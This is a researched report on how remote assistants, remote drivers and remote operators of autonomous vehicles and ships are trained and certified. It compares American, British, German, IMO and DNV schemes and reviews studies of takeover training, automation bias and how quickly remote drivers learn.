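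In the same study, remote drivers travelling at up to 6 km/h could still manoeuvre with a latency of 850 milliseconds. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds they could essentially control the vehicle, but it took more concentration. In another test, harmless objects triggered emergency braking, and operators either steered round them or drove over them at less than 1 km/h. The latencies tested were much longer than Germany's limit of 200 milliseconds, but the vehicle was moving slowly. A vehicle at 6 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in 850 milliseconds, while one at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 200. The Swiss result is a good reason to train people for slow rescue manoeuvres, but it isn't evidence about remote driving in normal traffic.

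Britain relies more on companies than on rules for individual supervisors. The *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* came into force on 15 May 2026 and allow companies to apply for permits to carry passengers. The UK government chose to introduce these permits before the full safety authorisation scheme and before licensing for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that companies in the pilot scheme must maintain a safety case that covers their arrangements for remote supervision. The guide's list of what the safety case must address includes no fixed qualification for remote supervisors, so each company presumably has to justify its own standard.

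### Senator Markey's inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry found that American companies worked differently from one another before California's new rules. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to each of Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. However, a total would be hard to interpret because it would count a question about a dirty cabin the same as one about a traffic light. Figures for each type of request would be more informative and would also help with training, since assistants most need simulator practice for requests that are dangerous and too rare to learn on the job.

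Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. At Motional, everyone had an American licence except a few people whose physical disabilities prevented them from getting one.

The senator's office considers Waymo's policy an unprecedented risk because traffic rules differ between countries. After the Waymo school bus incident, the office asked whether the assistant had an American licence. The concern is reasonable, but an American licence only partly addresses it, because rules also differ between states and a licence test does not measure whether someone can apply them over a video link. A better requirement would be to test assistants on the rules of each place where they advise vehicles. California requires only "a valid driver's license" and makes companies record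 which jurisdiction issued it, so the wording appears to allow foreign licences.

The office also asked for average and worst-case latency. A dash in the table marks a figure that its report does not contain.

| Company | Typical one-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | – |
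| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to the vehicle | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Waymo argued that network infrastructure affects latency more than distance does. The office replied that, by Waymo's own figures, latency is two-thirds higher overseas than domestically. The difference is a tenth of a second, however, and the office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Tesla's missing figures are more troubling, because its staff may also drive a car remotely. California now requires a company's safety case for driverless vehicles to include average and maximum latency, along with tests showing that the operation can cope with them.

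### Is the remote assistant's job safety-critical?

The companies' case depends on their assurance that the vehicles drive safely by themselves and ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that, even if an employee was working from outdated images, its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". On this view, the vehicle checks the road and decides whether to follow an assistant's advice, so bad advice wastes time but does not cause a crash.

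Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, disagrees. He argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that a remote person's role should be judged by whether their decisions can hurt someone, not by whether they have a steering wheel. An assistant may have to decide whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, or whether a car may enter the opposing lane to get round an obstruction. Koopman regards these as life-and-death driving decisions that the companies have relabelled as advice.

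Koopman's main real example is from January 2024, when a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. Koopman also imagines a variation on a San Francisco crash in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, then dragged her while pulling over without waiting for a reply from its remote centre. If the car had waited, and an assistant had approved the move and ignored signs that someone was trapped underneath, few people would call that assistant blameless.

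One reader replied to Koopman that advice could relax a car's normal driving rules without switching off its basic collision avoidance. A car told that a path is clear would still brake for a person standing in it. This is a fair point and probably what the companies mean. Koopman answered that collision avoidance also fails, citing a Cruise car that hit a bus its laser sensors had detected.

The car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, but it often requests help because it cannot identify what is in front of it. If it cannot tell whether a light is red, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, and a red light is not an obstacle that would trigger the brakes. Koopman is therefore right that some requests are safety-critical. This does not make the assistant the driver, as the companies sometimes seem to fear. Air traffic controllers do not fly aircraft,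 but aviation authorities train and license them because their mistakes can kill people.

Koopman also objects that if the computer is responsible for safety, the assistant is not, and a company has little legal reason to pay for skilled people. He predicts that competition will push companies towards cheap, poorly trained staff or even chatbots. He argues that in Oklahoma, where the law holds the ADS responsible for traffic violations, a fatal mistake by an assistant abroad could leave nobody responsible. The prediction about staff is speculative. Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months even though California does not require it, which is some evidence against the prediction.

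He would make the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever its computer is in charge, including when the computer follows bad advice. If the computer cannot handle a situation, it should hand over full control to a qualified human driver. He wants negligent remote staff to remain legally accountable, but he opposes a system in which their main purpose is to take the blame for the machine.

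The two positions imply different training. If the vehicle can reliably reject bad advice, a company can focus on teaching assistants to use the tools and answer quickly, and their driving history hardly matters. California's selection rules for assistants fit this view fairly well. Koopman wants every remote worker to hold a licence for the type of vehicle, preferably with a clean record. He also wants states to require defined training, periodic skill tests and a log of who handled each interaction. He suggests SAE J3018, the guidance for safety drivers, as a starting point. California's rules for assistants include the defined training but not the periodic tests or the log.

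Skill tests would also have to cover when not to give an answer. Koopman describes a tired assistant who presses "proceed" while a timer runs, to avoid a reprimand. A course could counter this by including ambiguous scenes in which the correct response is to say "I cannot tell" and keep the car where it is. This would work only if the employer did not penalise assistants for the delay.

California's rules base certification on the type of request, which would allow a company to match training to the possible harm. A short course may be enough for questions about whether a cabin is clean. For requests to enter an opposing lane or move after a crash, the company could require a good driving record, a test of local traffic rules and regular simulator checks. However, the rules do not require a company to treat the more dangerous requests differently.

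## How are remote operators of ships trained and certified?

Shipping, unlike road transport, has worldwide training standards, set by the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers of 1978 (STCW). An officer needs a certificate of competency to take charge of a watch, and governments issue these certificates according to tables in the STCW Code. Each table lists what an officer must be able to do, the knowledge required, how candidates can demonstrate their competence and how examiners should judge it. The tables distinguish an operational level, for officers in charge of a watch, from a management level, for masters, chief mates and senior engineers. Officers also need time at sea, which for taking charge of a navigational watch on a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more is at least 12 months within an approved training programme, or 36 months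 without one.

However, the convention covers seafarers serving on board. It dates from 1978, before merchant ships were navigated from shore, and according to the preamble to the MASS Code, the existing international rules are based on ships having a minimum crew on board. It is therefore unclear whether a person who navigates a cargo ship from shore needs an officer's certificate, even though they do an officer's work.

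### Training under the MASS Code

The MASS Code, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted in May 2026, recommends in its chapter on manning, training and watchkeeping (chapter 14) that remote operators at every level of responsibility be qualified "to a level not less than that required by" the STCW Convention. They should also complete training in remote operations, including an evaluation of what they have learned, and understand the systems of the ship and the remote operations centre well enough to operate them safely.

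Operators assigned to a particular ship have to learn its equipment, procedures and documents, and their own routine and emergency duties. The ship's mandatory drills should include the remote operations centre where appropriate. If the ship has a crew on board, they should practise responding to emergencies and system failures together with the remote operators. The crew also needs extra training in the ship's autonomous systems, matched to the tasks the crew still performs.

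The chapter sets no syllabus, course length or examination. An earlier draft listed what remote operators should know, including collision avoidance, cybersecurity, the limits of the autonomous systems and the dangers of relying on them too much. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission in the name of four countries and three maritime organisations, recommended replacing the list with general provisions. The sponsors argued that a voluntary code should stay general, as IMO's code for polar waters does on training, and that specialists could add the details later. The adopted chapter follows this approach. That is reasonable while few centres exist and their equipment varies, but as a result the training provisions no longer mention over-reliance on automation, which is a well-documented problem.

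The chapter's two statements about STCW do not quite match. Paragraph 14.4.2 recommends STCW-level qualifications for all remote operators. But according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), paragraph 14.1.2 provides only that the country where a ship is registered (its flag state) "may" consider STCW's standards for roles in a ROC.

The most likely reason for the weaker wording is that STCW's obligations on governments cover only people serving on board, and a voluntary code cannot extend a treaty to people ashore. A flag state can apply STCW's rules to people ashore under its own law. Paragraph 14.1.3 helps by allowing it to designate a ROC as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge and part of its machinery space. A country that does this could treat a shift in the ROC as a watch on the bridge and apply its existing rules. On this reading,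 paragraph 14.1.2 lets flag states use STCW, and paragraph 14.4.2 recommends the level they should aim for.

Each flag state decides how to qualify its remote operators until IMO's mandatory code for autonomous ships takes effect. IMO plans to adopt the code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group on autonomous ships agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. Before then, governments and companies are to report how the voluntary code works in practice, during what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the committee invited proposals for its next session, in December 2026. Some delegations want the phase to examine which skills masters and remote operators need.

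### A candidate in the British pilot scheme

Britain has a detailed, voluntary scheme for training and certifying remote operators. Its maritime regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, developed the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* with industry and universities and published it on 30 June 2025. The framework covers people who keep watch over unmanned vessels shorter than 24 metres and under 500 gross tonnage. IMO wrote the MASS Code for larger ships, and governments need to apply it below 500 gross tonnage only "as far as practicable".

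A candidate must already be a qualified mariner. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) accepts an STCW certificate at operational level, a certificate under Britain's code for workboats, or a deck officer's certificate for fishing vessels. Any limits on the certificate also apply ashore, so an officer who may work only in coastal waters cannot take charge of a vessel in mid-ocean from a remote operations centre.

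The first stage is a course of at least 40 contact hours. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) limits contact time to eight hours a day, so the course takes at least five days. It combines classroom teaching with simulator or practical exercises where appropriate, and the training provider decides the proportions. A candidate who passes every assessment receives an operational-level certificate of proficiency, a logbook and a training record book.

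After the employer provides further training on its procedures, the ROC and the particular vessel, the new operator may keep a navigational watch. Five days is short preparation for controlling an unmanned vessel in traffic. The scheme relies on the candidate's earlier seamanship for most of the job and on the employer to teach the rest.

In the second stage, the operator spends at least 120 hours on watch in a ROC, over at least 15 days. A day counts only if it includes four hours of watchkeeping, so someone who works the minimum each day needs 30 days. The centre must be able to control an unmanned vessel remotely and run a structured watch schedule. The operator takes part in ordinary operations, drills and maintenance, and works through the tasks in the record book. The company and the vessel's master then write testimonials, and the master must be satisfied with the operator's conduct.

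The assessor who signs off the tasks should have at least 400 hours' experience as a remote operator and hold the management-level certificate. An assessor can earn that certificate only by completing the same stage, so nobody will be qualified to assess the first candidates unless the agency makes exceptions at the start.

The third stage is another 40-hour course, at management level. By then the operator must also hold a management-level certificate as a mariner. Holders of a fishing certificate must first convert it to an STCW master's qualification for small vessels. Candidates have five years to complete all three stages, and a refresher course restarts the five years.

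To keep the certificate valid, an operator must take a refresher course and work at least 400 hours over 50 days every five years. That averages 80 hours a year, or ten eight-hour watches, which is a low minimum for a job in which manual skill fades without practice, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. An operator who falls short can apply for recertification with 300 hours over 40 days in the previous five years, and an approved training provider then reassesses parts of their training. Because both minimums count only hours on watch, an operator could meet them without ever having taken over from the automation in a real situation. Only drills and the refresher course would then exercise that skill.

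### What the operator has to be able to do

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* contains tables of competences in the same style as STCW's. Its management-level tables show what remote work requires in addition to ordinary seamanship.

Much of the extra material concerns the link to the vessel. Operators must check that there is enough bandwidth for the planned voyage, decide which functions and sensors take priority when the connection gets worse, and switch between communication systems at a safe moment. They must also recognise when a sensor has become unreliable, and predict from a weather forecast when one is about to become so. One criterion is that the operator notices when automated sensors are supplying "scanty information", a phrase from the international collision regulations, which warn officers against making assumptions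 from scanty radar information.

Other entries require the operator to use readings in place of what an officer on board would feel. The operator has to use heel, trim and rate of turn to keep the vessel's motion within safe limits during manoeuvres such as berthing, helping a person in the water and continuing with a degraded connection.

Before transferring control to another station or centre, the operator must schedule the transfer and prepare the team for losing control of the vessel during it. Operators must also intervene when an autonomous system exceeds safe limits. The cybersecurity requirements are more technical than an officer might expect. For example, the operator must be able to map the network segments of the centre and vessel, and know what to do if an attacker gets past a firewall.

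Some of the criteria for passing are vague. An operator should identify a faulty sensor "promptly", pass obstacles "at a safe distance" and work within "safe levels of latency", but the table gives no figures for these. Fixed figures would be hard to set for vessels of different sizes and speeds, so much depends on the examiner. For most entries, candidates can demonstrate competence through "one or more" of an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training and an examination. A provider could therefore assess an operator's response to a failing connection by written examination alone, although under the training descriptor providers should choose a method that suits the skill.

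Britain's independent training providers offer more of a check than companies in California and Germany that assess their own remote drivers, although the providers still examine the people they have taught. The agency must approve a provider's course. The provider must keep evidence of each candidate's competence for audits and cannot issue a certificate to anyone who has failed an assessment.

During the pilot, Britain's existing guidance for small unmanned vessels still applies. Under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Marine Guidance Note 703*, the vessel's owner or operator must make sure remote operators are trained and competent before they start work. Remote operators need the same certificates as people on a crewed workboat, plus training in remote operations, cybersecurity and the company's procedures. Those who use distress radio also need the corresponding radio certificate.

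An annex suggests topics for training in remote operations, and several match known weaknesses of remote supervision. Operators should be able to explain how cameras and screens affect their perception of depth and distance. They should allow for varying delays when plotting the vessel's position, and understand how sensor information can influence their attention and decisions. The owner adapts these topics to the vessel's operation and identifies any gaps in a person's knowledge. The pilot's main addition is therefore a common minimum that an outside provider assesses.

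### The European curriculum and the DNV standard

The British scheme adds short courses to an existing certificate. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), instead derives the competences operators need from the tasks they would perform. The project, CMOROC, considered a small container feeder, a ferry carrying vehicles and passengers, and a bulk carrier on long voyages. The researchers observed work on conventional ships, interviewed experts and modelled the tasks of a future remote operation centre. They then assigned the tasks to roles, worked out the competences each role required, and compared the results with the STCW tables.

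When a ship refuels, for example, an engineer on board can watch the hoses and check the process directly, while an engineer ashore has to monitor and control it remotely and rely on the terminal's staff for any manual work. The remote engineer therefore needs to know how to operate automated refuelling systems and coordinate with the terminal. Similarly, the checks before departure involve navigators, engineers and system administrators together, because software faults, like engine faults, can stop the ship.

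According to the comparison, remote navigators need almost everything in the STCW tables. They clearly don't need celestial navigation, and may not need to know about magnetic compasses. Medical care and personal safety matter only if people are on board. Remote engineers probably don't need to know about steam and gas turbines. They need less practice with hand tools, but must still understand repairs well enough to judge someone else's work.

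The proposed curriculum has a basic programme for the operational level and an advanced one for the management level. Each takes 600 hours over 15 weeks, including private study. Practical training follows or accompanies each programme. The basic programme gives a navigator 88 hours in simulators, more than twice the length of the entire first British course.

| | British pilot | CMOROC proposal, for navigators |
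|---|---|---|
| Vessels | Unmanned, under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage | Feeder, ferry and bulk carrier, with or without crew |
| First course | At least 40 contact hours | 456 hours of lectures, simulator training and exercises |
| Practical training at operational level | At least 120 hours over at least 15 days | 15 weeks |
| Management course | At least 40 contact hours | 468 hours of lectures, simulator training and exercises |
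| Practical training at management level | No separate minimum | 8 weeks |

The difference in vessels explains part of this gap. A CMOROC navigator learns to monitor a whole fleet and to supervise cargo operations, which a person controlling a small survey boat may never do. The two schemes also divide the work differently. In EMSA's *CMOROC / Project Summary* (2023), navigators monitor the fleet and intervene when something deviates from the plan, while senior navigators take direct control in emergencies. CMOROC trainees get their first real experience of direct control in the advanced programme, under supervision. The British scheme allows operators to take direct control of a vessel once they have completed the first course and their employer's own training.

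The length of the European courses was chosen partly for convenience and has a weaker basis than their content. Jung and colleagues report that the experts they consulted wanted programmes of about 15 weeks, which would fit into an academic term and not delay people who had already spent years on STCW training. Jung's team then checked that the modules fitted into that time. The British figure of 40 hours is no better supported in the agency's documents. Jung and colleagues present their curriculum as a basis for discussion, and they have no conclusive answer for some emergencies, such as how to evacuate a ferry's passengers with help from operators ashore. They also expected that there would be too few working ROCs at first to provide the practical training, so they would let trainees do some of it with manufacturers or in shipyards.

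DNV, a company that checks ships against technical standards (a classification society), wrote a standard, DNV-ST-0324, listing competences that others could use to build courses and examinations. It worked with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, the shipping company Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. The standard covers the monitoring and control of autonomous and remotely operated ships, and centres that only advise a crew on board using data from part of the ship, such as its engines. According to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*, it includes emergencies, teamwork in the centre, communication with outsiders on the ship's behalf and interaction with the automation.

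Companies are meant to supplement the standard with manuals and training for their own systems, so it is more adaptable than the CMOROC curriculum and suits a centre whose staff only monitor engines. However, the standard is private, and a certificate based on it has legal effect only if a flag state accepts it. CMOROC is not binding either, but its tables are laid out like those in STCW, so governments could add them to the convention more easily.

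The first edition of DNV's standard *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021) is no longer active. The GlobalSpec standards catalogue lists a newer edition, from October 2022, which suggests minimum knowledge and skills in navigation, machinery, communication and cargo, so DNV seems to have updated the standard rather than abandoned it. The accompanying *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021) is still marked as active, and DNV's *Certification bodies and examination centres of persons* still offers it as a framework for issuing certificates. The newer edition of the competence standard is the better basis for designing a course, provided DNV confirms that it is still current.

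The certification scheme gives guidance to the bodies that examine and certify operators, and also covers how candidates prepare, including practice in the centres themselves. DNV can certify the examination centres, simulators and training programmes. Employers can check in its online database that an operator's certificate is genuine and still valid.

### Do remote operators need experience at sea?

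An STCW certificate requires months or years of service on ships. People disagree about whether operators who will work only ashore should need that experience first.

The stricter draft came from Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, the Nautical Institute, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations and the International Transport Workers' Federation, a grouping of trade unions. They wanted remote watchkeepers to be qualified "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship", partly to avoid a two-tier system in which people ashore and on board have the same level of responsibility but different qualifications. The MASS Code allows crew and remote operators to share the watch on one ship, and if only one of them has an officer's training, the other may not recognise a dangerous order or know when to challenge it.

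The sponsors also argued that anyone the ship depends on must be able to intervene in any mode of operation, and that automation therefore does not reduce what an operator needs to know. They saw training in remote operations as an addition to a mariner's certificate, like the existing courses for polar waters or for dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place with its thrusters. This would leave the STCW tables unchanged. Remote operators who help with the watch could be ratings, seafarers below officer rank, and would need only a rating's qualification.

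The CMOROC comparison gives considerable support to the arguments of unions and masters' associations, although these groups have an interest in keeping the jobs for seafarers. If a remote navigator needs nearly everything in the STCW tables, the simplest way to ensure it is to require the certificate. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because the researchers began by analysing work on crewed ships and were therefore likely to find a need for the skills of people who work on them.

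The argument against compulsory sea time is that operators need these competences but may not have to acquire them at sea. People can learn the collision rules, radar and electronic charts in a classroom and a simulator, and STCW already allows candidates to demonstrate many skills through simulator training. Some of what an officer learns on board is also of little use in a ROC. An experienced officer on board can feel a change in the engine's vibration or the ship's roll, but an operator ashore has to read it from instruments. Requiring at least a year at sea would also exclude people who are good at supervising automation but do not want to go to sea. One of the MASS Code's aims is to avoid unintended regulatory barriers to new technology.

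Existing rules already partly reflect this view. Jung and colleagues concluded that system administrators do not need a maritime education, because navigators and engineers cover that side of the work, and a degree in computer science or electrical engineering may prepare them better. The MASS Code allows flag states to count work in a ROC as sea service when an officer renews a certificate, and Britain already does so. An operator could therefore qualify at 25 and still be in charge of ships at 50 without having been to sea in between. Germany and its co-sponsors, who are on the stricter side of the debate, do not object to this. They proposed deleting the renewal provision only because they thought STCW already allowed it. The dispute is therefore about a person's first years in the profession and how much of what they learn at sea lasts.

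The adopted wording allows both views. It omits the phrase "as if they were seafarers", and a qualification "to a level not less than" STCW's could mean the certificate itself or a shore-based course that a flag state considers equivalent. One flag state could therefore require sea time while another accepts simulator training, even if their operators supervise similar ships in the same waters.

The argument for sea experience is most convincing for large ships with people on board. Someone who has worked through a storm knows what a sharp turn does to crew and cargo, and how long a tired engineer takes to reach a failed pump. The argument is weaker for a ten-metre survey boat with nobody on board, where the operator mainly has to avoid other vessels and keep the connection working. The British scheme makes a similar distinction by accepting workboat and fishing certificates for small unmanned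 vessels. But every candidate must already be a mariner, so the scheme won't provide evidence of how well people without sea experience would do the job.

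## Does training make people better supervisors?

Training changes how people respond when automation fails, at least shortly after the course. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary drivers of partly automated cars, seafarers on a simulated bridge, and one company's remote drivers. No published experiment seems to have varied the training of remote assistants or of operators in a working remote operations centre, so anyone designing courses for them has to rely on results from related jobs.

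### Practising takeovers in a simulator

In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) randomly assigned 84 people with little or no knowledge of such cars to four groups of 21. One group had no preparation. Another watched a video about the automation, its limits and how to take over. The other two practised takeovers in a virtual-reality headset, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. All four groups then drove a simulated car that gave them ten seconds' notice to take control.

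Every kind of preparation improved people's first takeovers and how they handed control back to the car. But only practice with a wheel and pedals improved the quality of the takeover, as opposed to its speed. After three takeover requests, the other groups had caught up, including the people with no preparation.

People therefore seem to learn about as much from a few live takeovers as from the best of these courses. The main benefit of simulator practice is that supervisors can have their first serious failure where it does no harm, rather than in traffic.

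*Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018) compared practice in a simulator or a simple virtual reality headset with reading the user manual. When participants were then tested in a more realistic simulator, all of them responded to the takeover requests, but those who had practised responded faster. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites earlier simulator experiments by Payre in which training also helped ordinary drivers recover manual control.

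The 2018 experiment measured takeover quality by reaction time, which is a weak measure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. For example, a driver could grab the wheel within a second and swerve into the next lane.

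Takeover times also vary widely between studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. According to the review, times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. A training gain of half a second in a simulator may therefore be larger, smaller or absent on the road.

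These results apply best to remote drivers who wait for an automated driving system to call them, since they too have to start driving after a request. The results apply less well to safety drivers, who may get no warning. Remote assistants do not drive, so the useful part for them is practice in understanding an unfamiliar scene quickly.

For ships, *Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators* explored training with bridge simulators and with unmanned scale models on a lake. Controlling the models by laptop proved very effective for berthing, but the person at the laptop could see the model directly, unlike an operator in a distant centre.

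### Teaching people to doubt the automation

A course can also try to correct excessive trust, most obviously by telling people what the system cannot do. Telling people this did not prevent the collisions in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment. Ebnali and colleagues report that their courses had a "positive impact" on trust, but for a supervisor more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. A better measure would be whether people check the system more often when it is less reliable.

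A study from Newcastle University, *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), comes closer to such a measure. The researchers tested 60 seafarers, half qualified officers and half cadets with at least a year at sea. Thirty watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system shows without checking it. The other thirty watched a five-minute video about autopilots, electronic charts and radar. Each person then kept a 30-minute watch on a simulated bridge, with paperwork to complete and routine alarms every five minutes.

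After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift without warning. The ship turned to port by one degree a minute, while the radar still showed the planned heading. A second gyrocompass showed the true heading, so comparing the two would reveal the drift. At 25 minutes, an alarm sounded because the ship was too far off its track.

Of the 30 people who had watched the behavioural video, 15 noticed the fault, compared with three of 30 in the technical group. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 percentage points, but even 20 would be a lot for a five-minute video. The fastest person took 399 seconds to notice it, by which time the ship was almost seven degrees off course.

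Eight people switched the autopilot to the working compass, and only three of the 60 went on to diagnose the fault correctly, two from the behavioural group and one from the technical group. The behavioural video seems to have prompted people to look, without helping them much to work out what was wrong. Operators need both skills, and diagnosis probably requires practice with specific faults.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. Every participant watched one of the videos, so it is unclear whether the behavioural video helped or the technical one did harm, perhaps by making the equipment seem more dependable. Participants also went into the simulator immediately after watching, so the warning about complacency was a strong hint that something was about to go wrong. Supervisors weeks into a run of night watches would not have that hint.

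Even so, the study is probably the best available guide for remote operations centres, whose operators also have to notice when a plausible display is wrong. It suggests that a course should cover how people come to rely on automation as well as what the automation does. Prior experience may matter too. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, compared gamers with navigators as part of a larger experiment.

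### How quickly people learn to drive remotely

The most detailed data on remote drivers come from *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025). The paper uses data from Vay, the company where Hans works, on 25 drivers in training over more than 14,000 km on public streets in Las Vegas. They drove in daylight and without rain, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver in the car took over when the remote driver made a mistake.

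These interventions became much rarer over each driver's first 400 km (about 20 hours of driving), then levelled off. For the three most common types of error, the published figures work out at about 2.7 interventions per 100 km among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, and 0.3 among those with 200 to 800 km. Average speed rose from 11 to 14 mph over the same range, so slower driving does not explain the improvement.

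The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have causes other than learning. All 25 drivers contributed to the figures below 200 km, but only 16 to those above 500 km. If weaker drivers dropped out, the average would improve even if nobody learned anything. Safety drivers may also have intervened sooner when they knew that the remote driver was a novice. But both effects would have to be very large to produce an eightfold difference, so most of it is probably due to learning.

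Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, found a similar pattern with other measures. Among 14 drivers, the distance covered per minute stopped increasing after about 400 km of driving, while abrupt braking, steering and acceleration declined until about 600 km.

The same study examined whether drivers should train for the area where they will work. Ten drivers without such training made a sharp left steering movement every 19 km on average, compared with every 110 km for 13 drivers who had it. But the trained drivers worked on 9 km of streets and the others on 1,767 km, so familiarity from repeated driving could alone explain much of the difference.

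A comparison between two kinds of area training has a similar problem, because the groups differed in experience. Drivers who had studied every section of road braked less sharply than drivers who had practised typical scenarios, at an average of 2.89 metres per second squared against 3.08. But their greater experience may explain the difference, since they covered 77 percent of their distance after passing 500 km of remote driving, against 9 percent for the scenario group. Hans and colleagues recommend scenario training in general and detailed study of difficult places such as the Las Vegas Strip. This is a sensible compromise, but their data cannot show that it works better than either method alone.

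Remote drivers' own estimates of how long they took to adapt vary much more. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 working remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four. Some felt they had adapted to latency after one or two drives, others after six to eight weeks or a couple of months, and one after about 500 km. One interviewee thought full adjustment took up to six months, because depth and speed are hard to judge on a screen.

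These estimates do not necessarily contradict the curve from Las Vegas. A driver may stop making visible errors after 20 hours and still find the work exhausting. Of those surveyed, 69 percent found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle. A driver who has to concentrate hard on ordinary traffic may have little attention left for an emergency.

Slow learning also makes laboratory studies of latency harder to interpret. When untrained volunteers drive with a delay for half an hour, the results reflect both the delay and their inexperience. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which people operating a robot arm remotely were still getting faster over five trials, because they had practised too little beforehand.

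### What remote drivers get wrong

Safety drivers' interventions also show what a course should contain. Hans and Adamy used video to sort 183 interventions by cause, excluding those caused by technical failures or other road users' mistakes. The table gives the four main causes, and another 24 interventions had other causes.

| Error by the remote driver | Interventions | Of these, by drivers with less than 200 km |
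|---|---|---|
| Reacted too late to another road user or an obstacle | 69 | 49 |
| Began to leave the lane | 41 | 34 |
| Braked too late for a sign or traffic light | 35 | 27 |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 14 | Few at any level |

In 25 of the 27 cases where novices braked late for a sign or light, the driver had seen it and called it out but did not brake early or hard enough. These drivers needed to practise stopping at a line from gradually higher speeds, without the physical sensation of slowing down. Lessons in spotting hazards would have helped them little.

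The lane errors happened mostly at low speed, often during turns, and 32 of the 41 were to the left. Hans and Adamy suggest latency, weak feedback through the steering wheel or distorted spatial perception as possible reasons. Late reactions to other road users were also most common below 6 mph, and two-thirds of them happened at junctions. Training that treats slow driving as easy would therefore neglect many of these errors.

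Of the 14 problems with changing traffic lights, nine occurred above 19 mph and ten involved a wrong decision, such as trying to cross or braking too hard. Experience in an ordinary car may mislead people, because delay changes the point at which they can still stop comfortably. Novices could use a simulator to practise deciding whether to stop, repeatedly and with different delays, before they have to do it on the road.

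In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) rated the severity of the same interventions. In 104 cases, the likely result was a minor traffic violation or another road user having to react without an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. They do not know how many cases would have ended in a crash if the safety driver had done nothing.

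The researchers also surveyed 19 remote drivers, and 11 described braking as a challenge. The experienced drivers had worked out techniques for it. One lifted off the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary, and another lined up a marking on the screen with the stop line. Instructors could teach both techniques in the first lesson instead of leaving each driver to discover them.

### Do the gains last?

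None of these studies tested people again after weeks or months away from the task. The Newcastle researchers recommend repeating their test an hour, a day and a week after the video. The studies at Vay measured experience in kilometres, so they don't show how well a driver performs after a two-month break.

The remote drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed said that even experts had to drive daily to keep their skill. This is only their opinion, but it fits Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice. Drivers who wait for rare requests to take over would not get that much practice, and neither would ship operators who work only the minimum hours for a British certificate.

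Skill may also decline without any break. In the study of 14 drivers, some kinds of abrupt driving increased slightly between 800 and 1,000 km. Hans and colleagues attributed this to routine and settled habits. With so few drivers, the increase could be due to chance, but if their explanation is right, refresher training has to correct bad habits as well as restore lost skills.

### Testing for rare emergencies

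Course hours and pass rates are weak evidence of how someone will handle a failure eight months later on a quiet shift. Trainees in an examination know that something will go wrong, have usually rehearsed it recently, and are wide awake. Uber's driver in Tempe had completed her training before the crash. In the Newcastle experiment, at least 12 of the 15 qualified officers who had watched the technical video missed the compass fault.

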